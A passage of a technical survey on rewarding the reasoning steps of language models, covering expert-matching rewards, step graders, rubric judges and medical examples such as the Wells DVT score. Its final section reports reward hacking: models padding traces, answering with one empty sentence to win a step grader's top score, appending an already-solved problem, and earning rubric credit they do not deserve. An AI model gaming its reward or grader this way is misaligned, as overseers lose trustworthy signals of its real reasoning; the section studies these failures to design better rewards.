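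A discriminator can succeed by recognising an expert's style. To make this harder, Fanconi and colleagues corrupted some traces by flipping plus and minus signs, changing numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure, and labelled them as non-expert. This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 31% to 49%. Its reward then correlated at about 0.3 with correctness and less with formatting. In the smaller Llama model, one version of the reward still reflected style, as it correlated about equally with correctness (0.38) and with two measures of format (0.38 and 0.39).

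*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a related method that needs only the experts' answers, not their reasoning. A critic learns to distinguish an expert's answer from the policy's, and reinforcement learning trains both models to reason before they respond.

### Comparing solutions in gradient space

Two solutions can use the same method in different words. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, try to detect this by comparing the solutions' gradients, which describe how training on each solution would change the model. They hypothesize that solutions with similar reasoning have gradients that point in similar directions.

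Computing the full gradient for every response would be too expensive, so they use a shortcut at the model's last layer. At each token t, the layer receives a vector of internal activity, hₜ. A second vector, gₜ, measures how the prediction error would change if each entry of hₜ changed. The method multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, averages the products over the trace and scales the result to length 1. This gives one vector v for each text, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

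b = v(response) · v(expert)

A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. The reward for a right answer is

r = 1 + 0.5 × max(0, b − b̄)

where b̄ is the average similarity among the right answers to that question. Wrong answers get 0. Both kinds lose a little for bad formatting.

On six problems that have several well-known solutions, correct answers scored an average of 0.45 when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they used another. In one problem about an equilateral triangle, the expert rotated a point using complex numbers. Responses that did the same scored 0.52, while those that worked with distances scored 0.11. Six problems are a small sample, and Zheng and colleagues use a theoretical argument, rather than a separate experiment, to rule out the influence of length and formatting.

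They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10,000 problems whose published solutions had not been used in such training before. The model scored 8.1% on 400 Olympiad-level problems, compared with 7.0% for GRPO with an outcome reward, and 9.2% on AIME 2026, compared with 8.0%. These averages over ten training runs are more dependable than a single run, but the AIME gain is only about a third of a question. The extra computation lengthened training by 8.3%. When the team rewarded similarity alone, without checking the answer, the model did worse than with the outcome reward.

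### When only the decisions are recorded

Often there is no expert solution to compare with. A hospital's records may show which patients had an ultrasound scan but not why, and a poker program chooses a move without explaining it. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the model invent explanations for such decisions and keeps those that help the model predict what the expert decided.

The model, Qwen3-8B, sees a situation and a rough description of the expert's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls" in poker. It writes eight possible explanations. The value of an explanation z is

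Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

Here x is the situation and y is the expert's action. The first term is the model's probability of choosing that action after reading the explanation. The second is its probability without the explanation, estimated from four traces it writes without knowing the expert's action. If an explanation raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, Δ is 0.92. The method keeps the best two explanations with a positive Δ and fine-tunes the model to write them, followed by the expert's action. It repeats this for up to three rounds.

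The main comparison was with expert iteration, in which the model reasons without seeing the expert's choice and trains on the attempts that come closest to it. Both methods began with the same examples from a stronger language model. On a simplified poker game with card ranks absent from training, LeAct's policy was about a third as far from the expert's (0.72 against 2.07 on a standard measure of divergence). In a larger game, LeAct beat the model trained by expert iteration by 0.062 big blinds (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 0.028.

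Choosing explanations by Δ worked better than choosing them at random, but it was not enough by itself. When Yang and colleagues trained both LeAct and expert iteration on the model's own actions instead of the expert's, LeAct did worse. LeAct did best on a simulated robotics task, but that result doesn't test Δ, because the team selected those explanations by whether the resulting action matched the expert's.

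A positive Δ means that the explanation made the model more likely to choose the expert's action. An explanation can be plausible without having this effect, but the effect doesn't show that the explanation gives the expert's reason. A poker program computes its strategy numerically and may have no reason that anyone could put into words. An explanation can also raise the action's probability just by hinting at it. Yang and colleagues checked for one form of this and found that explanations quoting the expert's exact probabilities did not score higher than the rest. They also note that in poker the strategy written in the trace and the model's final action are nearly the same thing, which leaves room for less obvious hints.

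Without a filter of this kind, a model that knows the answer may simply argue towards it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured the answer's influence on such traces in three ways:

- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is how much less uncertain the model is about each next token when it can see the answer.
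- *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the answer is to predict from the question and trace together than from the question alone.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end backfired. Its traces mentioned the answer slightly less but depended on it more. On a common scale, lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 to 40.2, while trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one.

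Having the model write an outline first worked better. The outline gives each step's type, such as planning, inference or checking, and describes its purpose without including values. For example, a step might be "calculate the ratio", with the ratio itself left out. The model then writes the full trace from the outline. This reduced lexical anchoring to 30.3 and trajectory anchoring to 33.3, even though the model could still see the answer throughout.

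Training on ordinary backward traces lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 70.0 to 33.3. With outlines the score after training was 40.0, and with outlines from a specially trained teacher it was 44.2. Anchoring can't account for the whole fall, because the training questions came from a general chat site and contained little advanced mathematics. A fair test would train another copy of the model on forward traces for the same questions and give it the same exam. Peng and colleagues ran such a comparison only on a benchmark of general chat questions, where the gap was small (44.0 for ordinary backward traces and 45.2 for forward ones).

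### Valid steps the expert did not take

The main objection to rewarding matches is that an expert's solution is one of many. A model that finds another valid solution loses reward for differing from the expert, even if its solution is shorter or easier to follow. Text matching can even penalise a change of order. If the expert lists "tenderness, oedema" and the model lists "oedema, tenderness", the score is only 0.56, although the order doesn't affect the Wells total.

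Deng and colleagues can reply that the model's private thinking is unconstrained and that an outcome reward, added afterwards, gives full credit to any route that reaches the right answer. But that reward helps only if the model still tries routes other than the expert's when it is added. They also say the text comparison can be replaced, but leave testing other similarity measures to future work.

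Zheng and colleagues respond that their method never gives a right answer less than the base reward of 1, whatever route it takes. This is true of the reward, but the advantage drives training, and a right answer can still have a negative advantage. For example, in a group of four right answers, two might have a similarity of 0.45 and two a similarity of 0.13. The average is 0.29, so the rewards are 1.08, 1.08, 1 and 1. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, which discourages the two unconventional solutions as strongly as if they had been wrong. A plain outcome reward would have given all four an advantage of zero.

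Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this effect and intend it, because they consider the published solutions more concise and better reasoned than the alternatives. The model's chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 tries rose on every mathematics benchmark, so training didn't reduce how many problems it could solve. But this measure doesn't count how many different methods the model uses, and the average similarity of its right answers to the expert's rose from 0.10 to 0.42 during training.

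In *Prototype Entropy Alignment*, Pan, Chen and colleagues reward a trace for where the model is most uncertain about its next token, rather than for matching the content of a solution. They divide each trace into ten equal parts, record how the most uncertain fifth of the tokens are spread among them, and group the patterns from good traces into 15 prototypes. A new trace earns a reward if its pattern is close to any prototype. If it resembles none of them but a separate reward model rates it highly, it earns a "discovery" reward, and its pattern can join the collection. This leaves the model free to choose its route, but the pattern carries no information about whether the steps are true, so a trace with an arithmetic error could match a prototype as closely as a correct one.

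LeAct avoids the problem for explanations, since it may keep any explanation that leads to the expert's action. It doesn't avoid it for decisions, because an equally good action that the expert never takes gets no credit. This matters less for the poker programs, which give probabilities for several actions, so the model learns the whole distribution. But a hospital record usually contains only the doctor's one decision.

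How much this matters depends on why the expert's solution is being used. In a mathematics problem, any valid proof will do. A hospital that has adopted the Wells score may want the model to go through its ten items even if another method would work, but it has no reason to require a particular order or wording. To check that the items are covered without penalizing changes in order or wording, the reward has to assess what each step does, as the rubrics and step graders in "Rewarding steps that a grader approves" are meant to do.

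## Rewarding steps that a grader approves

A grader judges whether a step is true or whether it does what the procedure requires. It needs a standard other than an expert's solution, such as a set of guidelines, a rubric or a map of the evidence in the case.

### Checking steps against guidelines

Step graders began in mathematics, and "Checking whether more answers are right" covers their early history. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained one for medical questions in *Med-PRM*. Its input is the question, the trace with a marker after every step, and passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical references. A search system picks passages related to the question and a trace.

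After each step, the grader predicts either "+" or "−". The step's score is the probability of "+":

s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the raw values that the network computes for "+" and "−". If a is 2 and b is 0, the score is 0.88. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical step graders, counts a step as correct if it scores at least 0.5. Yun and colleagues give the whole trace the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a trace with step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.85 gets 0.30.

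The grader learns from labelled steps, and expert labels are expensive. A common substitute is to have a model finish the trace several times from a given step and score the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. On a hard question, most attempts fail even if the step is sound. One training trace was about a patient with eye symptoms of Graves' disease, an autoimmune thyroid disorder. Its first two steps were correct, but the fifth gave the wrong mechanism for the symptoms. This method gave the first two steps low scores as well.

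Yun and colleagues instead gave Google's Gemini-2.0-flash the passages, the question, the correct answer and the trace, and had it mark each step 0 or 1. Gemini passed the first two steps of the Graves' trace and failed the fifth and sixth. Labelling traces for about 11,700 questions this way cost around $20.

To check the labels, two senior medical students marked 180 steps from six questions, and a physician reviewed their marks. On the three hard questions, Gemini's labels had a correlation of 0.71 with the human marks, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for two versions of labelling by completion. On the three easy questions, the gap was small (0.74 against 0.64 and 0.70). Six questions is a very small sample. The comparison also tests labels that Gemini produced with access to the correct answer, which the trained grader does not have.

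Yun and colleagues mainly used the grader to choose among answers. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exams, single answers from Llama-3.1-8B were right 68.8% of the time. A majority vote over 64 answers reached 74.9%, and weighting each vote by the grader's score for its trace raised this to 78.2%. Taking the answer from the highest-scoring trace gave 77.0%. Graders trained on completion labels did worse than a plain majority vote when used this way.

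They also fine-tuned the model on the traces that the grader ranked highest, which slightly lowered the accuracy of its single answers, to 67.2%. They did not try the grader as a reward in reinforcement learning, so their results show that it can identify better traces but not whether it can be used to train a model to write them.

### Judge models and fixed rules

A judge model needs no special training, because the criteria are in its prompt. Developers can change a criterion by rewriting a sentence, but they pay for a call to the judge every time they score a text.

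Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, use a judge to grade advice about hospital patients. The policy reads the patient's record up to a certain moment and answers a question about what to do next. Another model call, which has access to the rest of the hospital stay, writes a rubric for that one case. The judge receives the earlier record, the question, the response, the rubric, a reference answer and a list of the later events that support it. It returns true or false for each criterion. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the reward is

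r = (points from all criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

with anything below 0 raised to 0. Suppose a rubric for the Wells patient gives 10 points for recommending a scan, 5 for citing the calf measurement and −10 for inventing an earlier DVT. A response that does all three scores 5/15, or 0.33. Under the equally weighted Wells rubric described earlier, the same invention still left a score of 86%.

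The later record shows what the doctors did, which may not have been the best choice. Nagar and colleagues exclude patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, but a patient can recover despite a poor decision. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-8B's rubric score from 75.3% to 78.0%. Merging the trained model's weights with those of the original added another 7.0 points, so most of the gain did not come directly from the rubric reward. The judge also scores each response as a whole, so it cannot credit steps separately.

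Some procedures are precise enough for a program to check the steps. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies fixed rules to risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge whether a medical study's design may have distorted its results. The assessment guidelines specify which findings lead to which rating. Rewarding steps checked by these rules gave an F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) 6.5% higher than rewarding the final rating alone. This approach would suit the last three criteria of the Wells rubric.

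### Overlap with an evidence graph

*MedCEG* compares the trace with a reference graph that links the patient's findings to the diagnosis. During training, a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, extracts a graph from each trace the policy writes. A program matches its concepts and links to those in the reference graph by similarity of meaning, so the wording can differ. It then computes three scores:

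- *Node coverage* finds the closest match in the trace for each reference concept and averages the similarities.
- *Structural correctness* is the share of reference links that the trace contains.
- *Chain completeness* is the share of reference links that lie in the largest connected piece of what the trace recovered.

Suppose the reference graph for the Wells patient has five links. Tenderness, calf swelling and oedema each lead to the total of three points, the total leads to "DVT likely", and "DVT likely" leads to the ultrasound scan. A trace mentions all six concepts but never connects the total with "DVT likely". Its node coverage is 1 and its structural correctness is 4/5. Without the missing link, the graph splits in two, and the larger piece has three links, so chain completeness is 3/5. With equal weights, the reasoning score is 0.8. The full reward adds points for a correct answer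 and the required format.

All three scores measure only how much of the reference graph the trace covers, so additions such as an invented earlier DVT would not lower them. The objection to matching an expert's solution also applies, because the reference graph comes from a single explanation and a sound argument through other findings would score poorly. The method does not require training a step grader, but every response needs an extraction call to a 120-billion-parameter model.

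The developers started from Llama-3.1-8B and first fine-tuned it on explanations that followed the graphs. The averages below were calculated from the individual benchmark scores, because the published averages for the final model (58.6 and 64.1) do not match those scores.

| Stage of training | Three benchmarks similar to the training data | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.0 | 53.4 |
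| After fine-tuning | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with the graph reward | 56.9 | 64.5 |

Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. Reinforcement learning without the reasoning score barely improved on the fine-tuned model. Of the three scores, chain completeness mattered most. Leaving it out lowered performance by 2.0 points on the first set of benchmarks and 1.3 on the second. Performance collapsed when the developers rewarded overlap with the full graph instead of only the links that lead to the diagnosis. They suggest that requiring so many links left the model too little room to explore.

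The *MedCEG* evaluation also included AlphaMed-8B, which was trained with an outcome reward only. It matched the final MedCEG model on MedQA, at 75.4%, but three judge models scored its reasoning 0.98 for logical coherence, on a scale where MedCEG averaged 8.64 over all criteria. Training with only an outcome reward can evidently produce equally accurate answers but poor written reasoning.

### How FaithMed scores a step

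During reinforcement learning, FaithMed applies its rubric, with three criteria for each of the five stages of evidence-based medicine, to individual steps. A step consists of some reasoning followed by one action, either a search or a final answer. The criteria that apply depend on the step's position:

| Situation | Criteria that apply |
|---|---|
| The step is the first one | Ask |
| The step ends in a search | Acquire |
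| The step follows a search that returned documents | Appraise and apply |
| The step ends in an answer | Assess |

These rules are cumulative, so six criteria apply to a first step that ends in a search, and nine apply to an answer that follows a successful search. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, receives the step, the documents from the previous search and the relevant criteria, and marks each criterion as met or unmet.

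Zhang and colleagues use one judge call per step, no matter how many criteria there are. Training ran for 300 rounds, with 32 questions per round and eight responses per question, for a total of 76,800 responses and at least as many judge calls. The training took about 32 hours on four H100 processors.

The raw marks are hard to compare, because searches and answers are graded on different criteria, and a good step is easier to take after useful documents than after irrelevant ones. FaithMed therefore compares steps taken in similar situations. All first steps for the same question form one group. Later steps for that question are grouped together if the documents before them are nearly the same, with a text similarity of at least 0.8. For each criterion, the method subtracts the group's average mark, so a step gets no advantage from being graded on easy criteria. It then combines the results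 into one process score per step and normalises the scores within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. A step with no similar steps to compare it with gets a process advantage of zero.

The final advantage of a step is

A = A(outcome) + λA(process), with λ = 0.05

Suppose the model answers a question four times, and each response begins with a search. The judge finds that the four first steps meet 5, 3, 3 and 1 of their six criteria. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the process advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The table shows the total advantage of each first step in two cases.

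| Response | Criteria met | 0.05 × process advantage | Total if only responses 1 and 4 are right | Total if all are right or all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +0.07 | +1.07 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.07 | +0.93 | −0.07 |

In the last column, only the process term is left, so training favors the first step of response 1 over that of response 4, even if every response failed.

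In a mixed group, the process term can rarely reverse the direction of the update. With eight responses, the outcome advantage has a magnitude of at least 0.38, while the process term for a first step is at most 0.05 × 2.65, or about 0.13. A poor first step in a response with the right answer is still reinforced, only slightly less, so FaithMed reduces the problem of crediting bad steps in successful responses but doesn't remove it. A larger λ would reverse more of these updates but also give the judge's mistakes more influence.

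### Credit by step or by episode

A simpler design would combine all the rubric marks from one response into a single score and apply it to every step. Zhang and colleagues call the complete response, including its searches, an episode. They compared the two designs on seven medical benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The last two columns are for models they had first fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

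| Reward in reinforcement learning | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, fine-tuned first | 4B, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Outcome and one process score per episode | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Outcome and a process score per step | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Adding one score per episode to the outcome reward barely improved results, and after fine-tuning it made them slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit. Suppose an episode begins with a search that meets all six of its criteria, but the model then misreads the documents and meets none of the nine criteria for its answer. The episode meets 6 of 15 criteria, so the search and the misreading both get a score of 0.4. The problem is worst for early searches, because only a few of the criteria concern them and the rest of their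 score depends on later steps. Comparing similar steps while still giving them the episode's score helped only a little. Giving each step its own score as well produced the large improvement.

Without prior fine-tuning, step scores beat the outcome reward by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. These average to the 5.8-point gain in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 10.8 points, which the table does not support. With prior fine-tuning, the gains shrink to 1.1 and 2.1 points.

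Part of the reason is one benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations much like the Wells score. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.0 on it with the outcome reward and 56.5 with step scores, which accounts for more than half of the model's average gain. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 2.5 points, and accuracy on one of them, MMLU-Pro-Health, fell from 66.1 to 63.5. But fine-tuning on the teacher's traces, without any reinforcement learning, reached 57.8 on MedCalc-Bench, so the model could also learn by imitation what step scores had taught it there.

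However, both models did best when they skipped fine-tuning and trained with step scores from the start. The process term's large effect is also surprising, since its weight was only 0.05. This may be because it acts on nearly every question, including those from which the model learns nothing under an outcome reward. Zhang and colleagues could test this by applying the process term only to groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

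### What FaithMed's process scores measure

The same rubric was also used to evaluate the reasoning. The scores below are the percentages of criteria met by the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training, and by its teacher.

| Stage | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 87.0 | 90.4 | 94.7 |
| Acquire | 30.2 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Appraise | 26.1 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
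| Apply | 23.3 | 41.4 | 46.2 |
| Assess | 9.0 | 19.1 | 14.6 |

The model was trained to satisfy these criteria, so an increase in its score shows that training worked as intended, but is weaker evidence that a doctor would find the reasoning better. The model evidently learns what the judge checks, since leaving one stage's criteria out of the reward in Zhang and colleagues' experiments lowered the smaller model's score for that stage by 8 to 9 points in four of the five cases.

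The judge that supplied the reward also marked the test. To check the marks, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash, a newer model from the same developer, mark the traces again. The average scores were nearly identical (50% and 51%), but the two judges agreed on only 80% of individual marks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52, and only 0.41 for "acquire". Two judges can therefore give similar averages while disagreeing about many single steps, which the training signal depends on. Two related models may also miss the same errors (see "How models raise the score without reasoning better").

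The "assess" score, for reviewing one's own reasoning, more than doubled but stayed below 20% for both trained models. The low scores may partly reflect the criteria, which ask for a statement of uncertainty, a visible change of mind and a discussion of trade-offs, because a straightforward exam question may call for none of these. Still, reviewing remained the weakest stage by a wide margin, and it is where a model might catch its own mistakes.

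### Rewarding the form of the reasoning

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, combine several objectives in one reward without using a judge during training:

r = 10 × accuracy + form + 0.5 × consistency

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The form score is 1 if the response separates its analysis from its conclusion and divides the analysis into an intuitive and an analytical part. It rises to 1.5 if the conclusion refers to the analysis. Consistency is the share of the text that the program counts as useful, which discourages stray output such as passages in another language. The maximum total reward is 12. Simple rules determine all three scores, so the reward takes very little computation, but it does not distinguish a sound analysis from a false one in the same format.

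Clinical-R1 gives accuracy ten of the twelve reward points, but this weighting has no effect when all the answers are wrong. Suppose four wrong responses are all perfectly consistent, and only one refers back to its analysis. Their rewards are 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Because Clinical-R1 adds the scores together before normalising them, this small difference in form produces the same advantages as one right answer among three wrong ones. FaithMed normalises the process scores separately and then multiplies them by 0.05, so its process term for the response that refers back would be +0.09.

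Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on traces from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it on MedQA questions. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point but rewarded it only for accuracy and basic formatting.

| Benchmark | Original model | Accuracy and basic format | Full Clinical-R1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 42.0 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| MedMCQA | 46.8 | 48.9 | 58.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 10.5 | 12.6 | 16.1 |

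The average gain over the simpler reward is 4.9 points, most of it from MedMCQA. Oddly, a reward for layout helps most on questions from a different exam, and Gu and colleagues do not isolate the cause. They note that this kind of training can be unstable, especially without the initial fine-tuning, so repeated runs would be useful.

Language models also counted certain features of the reasoning. On MedQA, the full reward raised the average number of corrections to earlier steps from 2.3 to 3.3 per response, and explicit links between the patient's findings and a medical inference from 4.7 to 5.8. Unsupported or invented claims fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.76 per response, but the original model made only 0.69. The paper's "faithfulness" score counts accurate and relevant medical claims, so it measures grounding. Such counts also tend to rise with length, and a response can contain both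 more accurate claims and more invented ones.

### Criteria that the model writes itself

Clinical-R1 and FaithMed keep the same criteria throughout training. A criterion no longer distinguishes good responses from bad ones once every response meets it. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose RLCER, a method in which the model writes new criteria as it trains.

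1. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times.
2. With a different prompt, the same model reads each response and proposes 5 to 15 criteria for judging the reasoning. They cover matters such as planning, self-checking and staying on the subject, and carry between −5 and +5 points each.
3. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, the verifier, decides which traces meet which criteria.
4. A criterion counts only if some traces meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer.
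5. Each trace gets a process score between 0 and 1 from the criteria that count, plus +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one.

A right answer therefore earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. The model also earns a reward equal to the share of its criteria that count as useful, plus a point for correct formatting. Without the reward for useful criteria, the criteria's average correlation with correctness stayed flat during training, and they became easier for the model to satisfy. With the reward, the correlation rose and the process score became harder to earn.

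The filter in step 4 needs both right and wrong answers. If all eight responses succeed or all eight fail, no criterion can correlate with correctness, so none counts. RLCER therefore has no process signal in these groups, whereas in FaithMed the process term is the only thing that distinguishes the responses.

Eight responses are also too few to measure a correlation well. Suppose half of them are right, and half meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. The criterion passes the filter if at least three of the four responses that meet it are right. This happens by chance in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24% of the time. The effects of such criteria should cancel out over many questions, but they add noise to each update.

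Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with an outcome reward on three mathematics and four general science benchmarks. RLCER raised the average score from 46.9 to 48.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.1 to 42.9 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

These gains are smaller than FaithMed's and uneven. On the medical questions, for instance, the larger model lost 1.8 points and the smaller one gained 3.1, but that test has only 100 questions.

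Another experiment removed the reward for right answers and trained on the process score alone. Accuracy in mathematics still improved, whereas with random scores it did not improve and dropped suddenly after about 200 rounds. The criteria therefore clearly carry useful information, but some of it comes from the correct answers, because the filter uses those answers to decide which criteria count.

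RLCER needs no human labels, but it does need a stronger model. Sheng and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 40,000 examples from a stronger one, half of them showing how to write criteria, and trained the verifier on the stronger model's judgements. Writing criteria for every response also makes training take longer. RLCER is further limited for expert work because it selects criteria by whether they predict a right answer. It would discard a safety check that rarely changes the answer, even if every specialist insisted on it.

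## How models raise the score without reasoning better

A grader scores only the written reasoning, and a model can change what it writes without changing how it decides. Suppose a rubric for the Wells patient rewards traces that compare DVT with a rival diagnosis. The model could learn to weigh the rival diagnosis properly, or it could learn to add "a calf strain is possible but less likely" to every trace, whatever the patient's symptoms. Both earn the same points, but the second is easier to learn. Researchers call this shortcut reward hacking. It requires no intent, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores above average, including text that the grader overrates.

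Training also moves the policy's outputs away from the texts on which developers tested the grader. Pan and colleagues note in their survey of reward modelling that a trained grader learns from a finite set of examples, while the policy drifts towards text unlike any of them. So validating a rubric before training ("Writing an expert procedure down so that it can be scored") cannot rule out hacking later.

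### Step graders as the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with a step grader's score as its only reward. With the Skywork grader, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a grader from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Each trace's reward was the Qwen grader's score for its worst step, and a trace with no mathematics in it has no bad step to lower that score.

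To find out what Skywork had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model had scored 0.246. The share of the gain that came from wording was therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43

The other 57% remained after the rewording, but accuracy hardly changed, so it is not evidence of better reasoning either. These problems are very hard for such a small model, so the experiment shows how far a score can rise without a matching rise in accuracy, but not how often this would happen on easier problems.

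An ordinary test would have missed the weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions that no model had optimised for the grader, the scores from a larger version of Skywork changed by only 0.02 on average.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes other tricks. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models split simple arithmetic into more and more steps, and the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. If one of ten steps is wrong, the average is 0.90. Splitting each of the nine correct steps in two raises it to 18/19, or 0.95, without fixing the mistake. With another version of the reward, solutions collapsed to a single step. In a third case, the model failed the problem and then appended a different one that was already solved, and the grader gave full marks.

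An outcome reward would have given no credit for the empty sentence or the appended problem. It is less effective against padding, because a padded trace can still end in the right answer.

### Padding with true sentences

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small models to answer questions about a supplied passage. If the answer was wrong, the whole trace got −1. If it was right, each sentence in the trace got +1 when a grader found that the passage supported it and −1 when it did not. The models began to write sentences that were correct but added nothing. In the Wells example, a trace could state that one calf is 4 cm larger, then that the calves differ by 4 cm, and get +1 for each sentence.

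Nie and colleagues countered this with what they call an information gain penalty:

1. A small model that compares sentences by meaning finds the earlier sentence most similar to the new one.
2. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the grader has approved the new sentence, the sentence counts as redundant.
3. The penalty is 0.2 × L, where L is the number of redundant sentences so far that match the same earlier sentence.

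The first restatement receives 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. A second penalty applies when the trace repeats sequences of words.

On five question-answering benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with both the information gain penalty and a cruder penalty on repeated words averaged 62.3 for accuracy, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. Removing the information gain penalty lowered the average to 61.1, while removing the penalty on repeated words lowered it much more, to 54.7.

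The information gain penalty only detects restatement. A true but irrelevant remark about the patient's occupation would get full marks because nothing earlier resembles it. A model could also reword a point gradually, so that each version is closest to the one just before it. L would then stay at 1, and every restatement would score 0.8.

Rewards for coverage also encourage padding. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques was first rewarded for how many of a human critic's points it covered. It wrote more and more critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. Penalizing irrelevant points as well worked for a while, but later in training the model repeated identical critiques. Its process reward and response length rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then told the judge to check for repetition first. MedCEG's graph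 scores are vulnerable to the first problem, in which a model writes more to increase its coverage.

### Credit for criteria that the response does not meet

Most studies of rubric hacking score complete responses to open questions, not reasoning traces alone. In both cases, the judge must decide whether a text meets a criterion.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. One version learned from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different developers, not used in training, then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

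Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria for which the training judge had newly begun to give credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel considered most of the new credit the model was earning undeserved. The true share may be higher, because credit for a criterion counted as undeserved only if the panel was unanimous. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

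GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, which might have seemed good enough. FaithMed's two judges agreed with each other about as often, although the figures aren't directly comparable.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. There were three causes, each responsible for about a third:

- The response met only part of the criterion. For example, a trace names calf strain but never compares it with DVT.
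- The judge read something into the response. It might credit a total of three points because the findings imply it, although the trace never gives a total.
- The judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting "leg swelling" where the criterion asks for the difference between the calves.

The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

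*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the judges more directly. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit, deleting everything that met a given criterion. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the credits, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content, the judges awarded 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. So the judges responded to the missing content, but not nearly enough. Any required content that GPT-5.5 failed to delete would make the judges look worse than they are.

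In one of Fan and Yoon's cases, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model writes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

One such award can change which response GRPO reinforces. Suppose the judge scores four responses about the Wells patient out of ten, with three points for comparing DVT with a rival diagnosis. Response A's only attempt at a comparison is to say that leg swelling has many causes, but the judge gives it the three points. The judge marks everything else correctly.

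| Response | Judge's score | Advantage | Corrected score | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0.5 | −1.51 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.90 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.90 |
| D | 0.6 | −1.41 | 0.6 | −0.30 |

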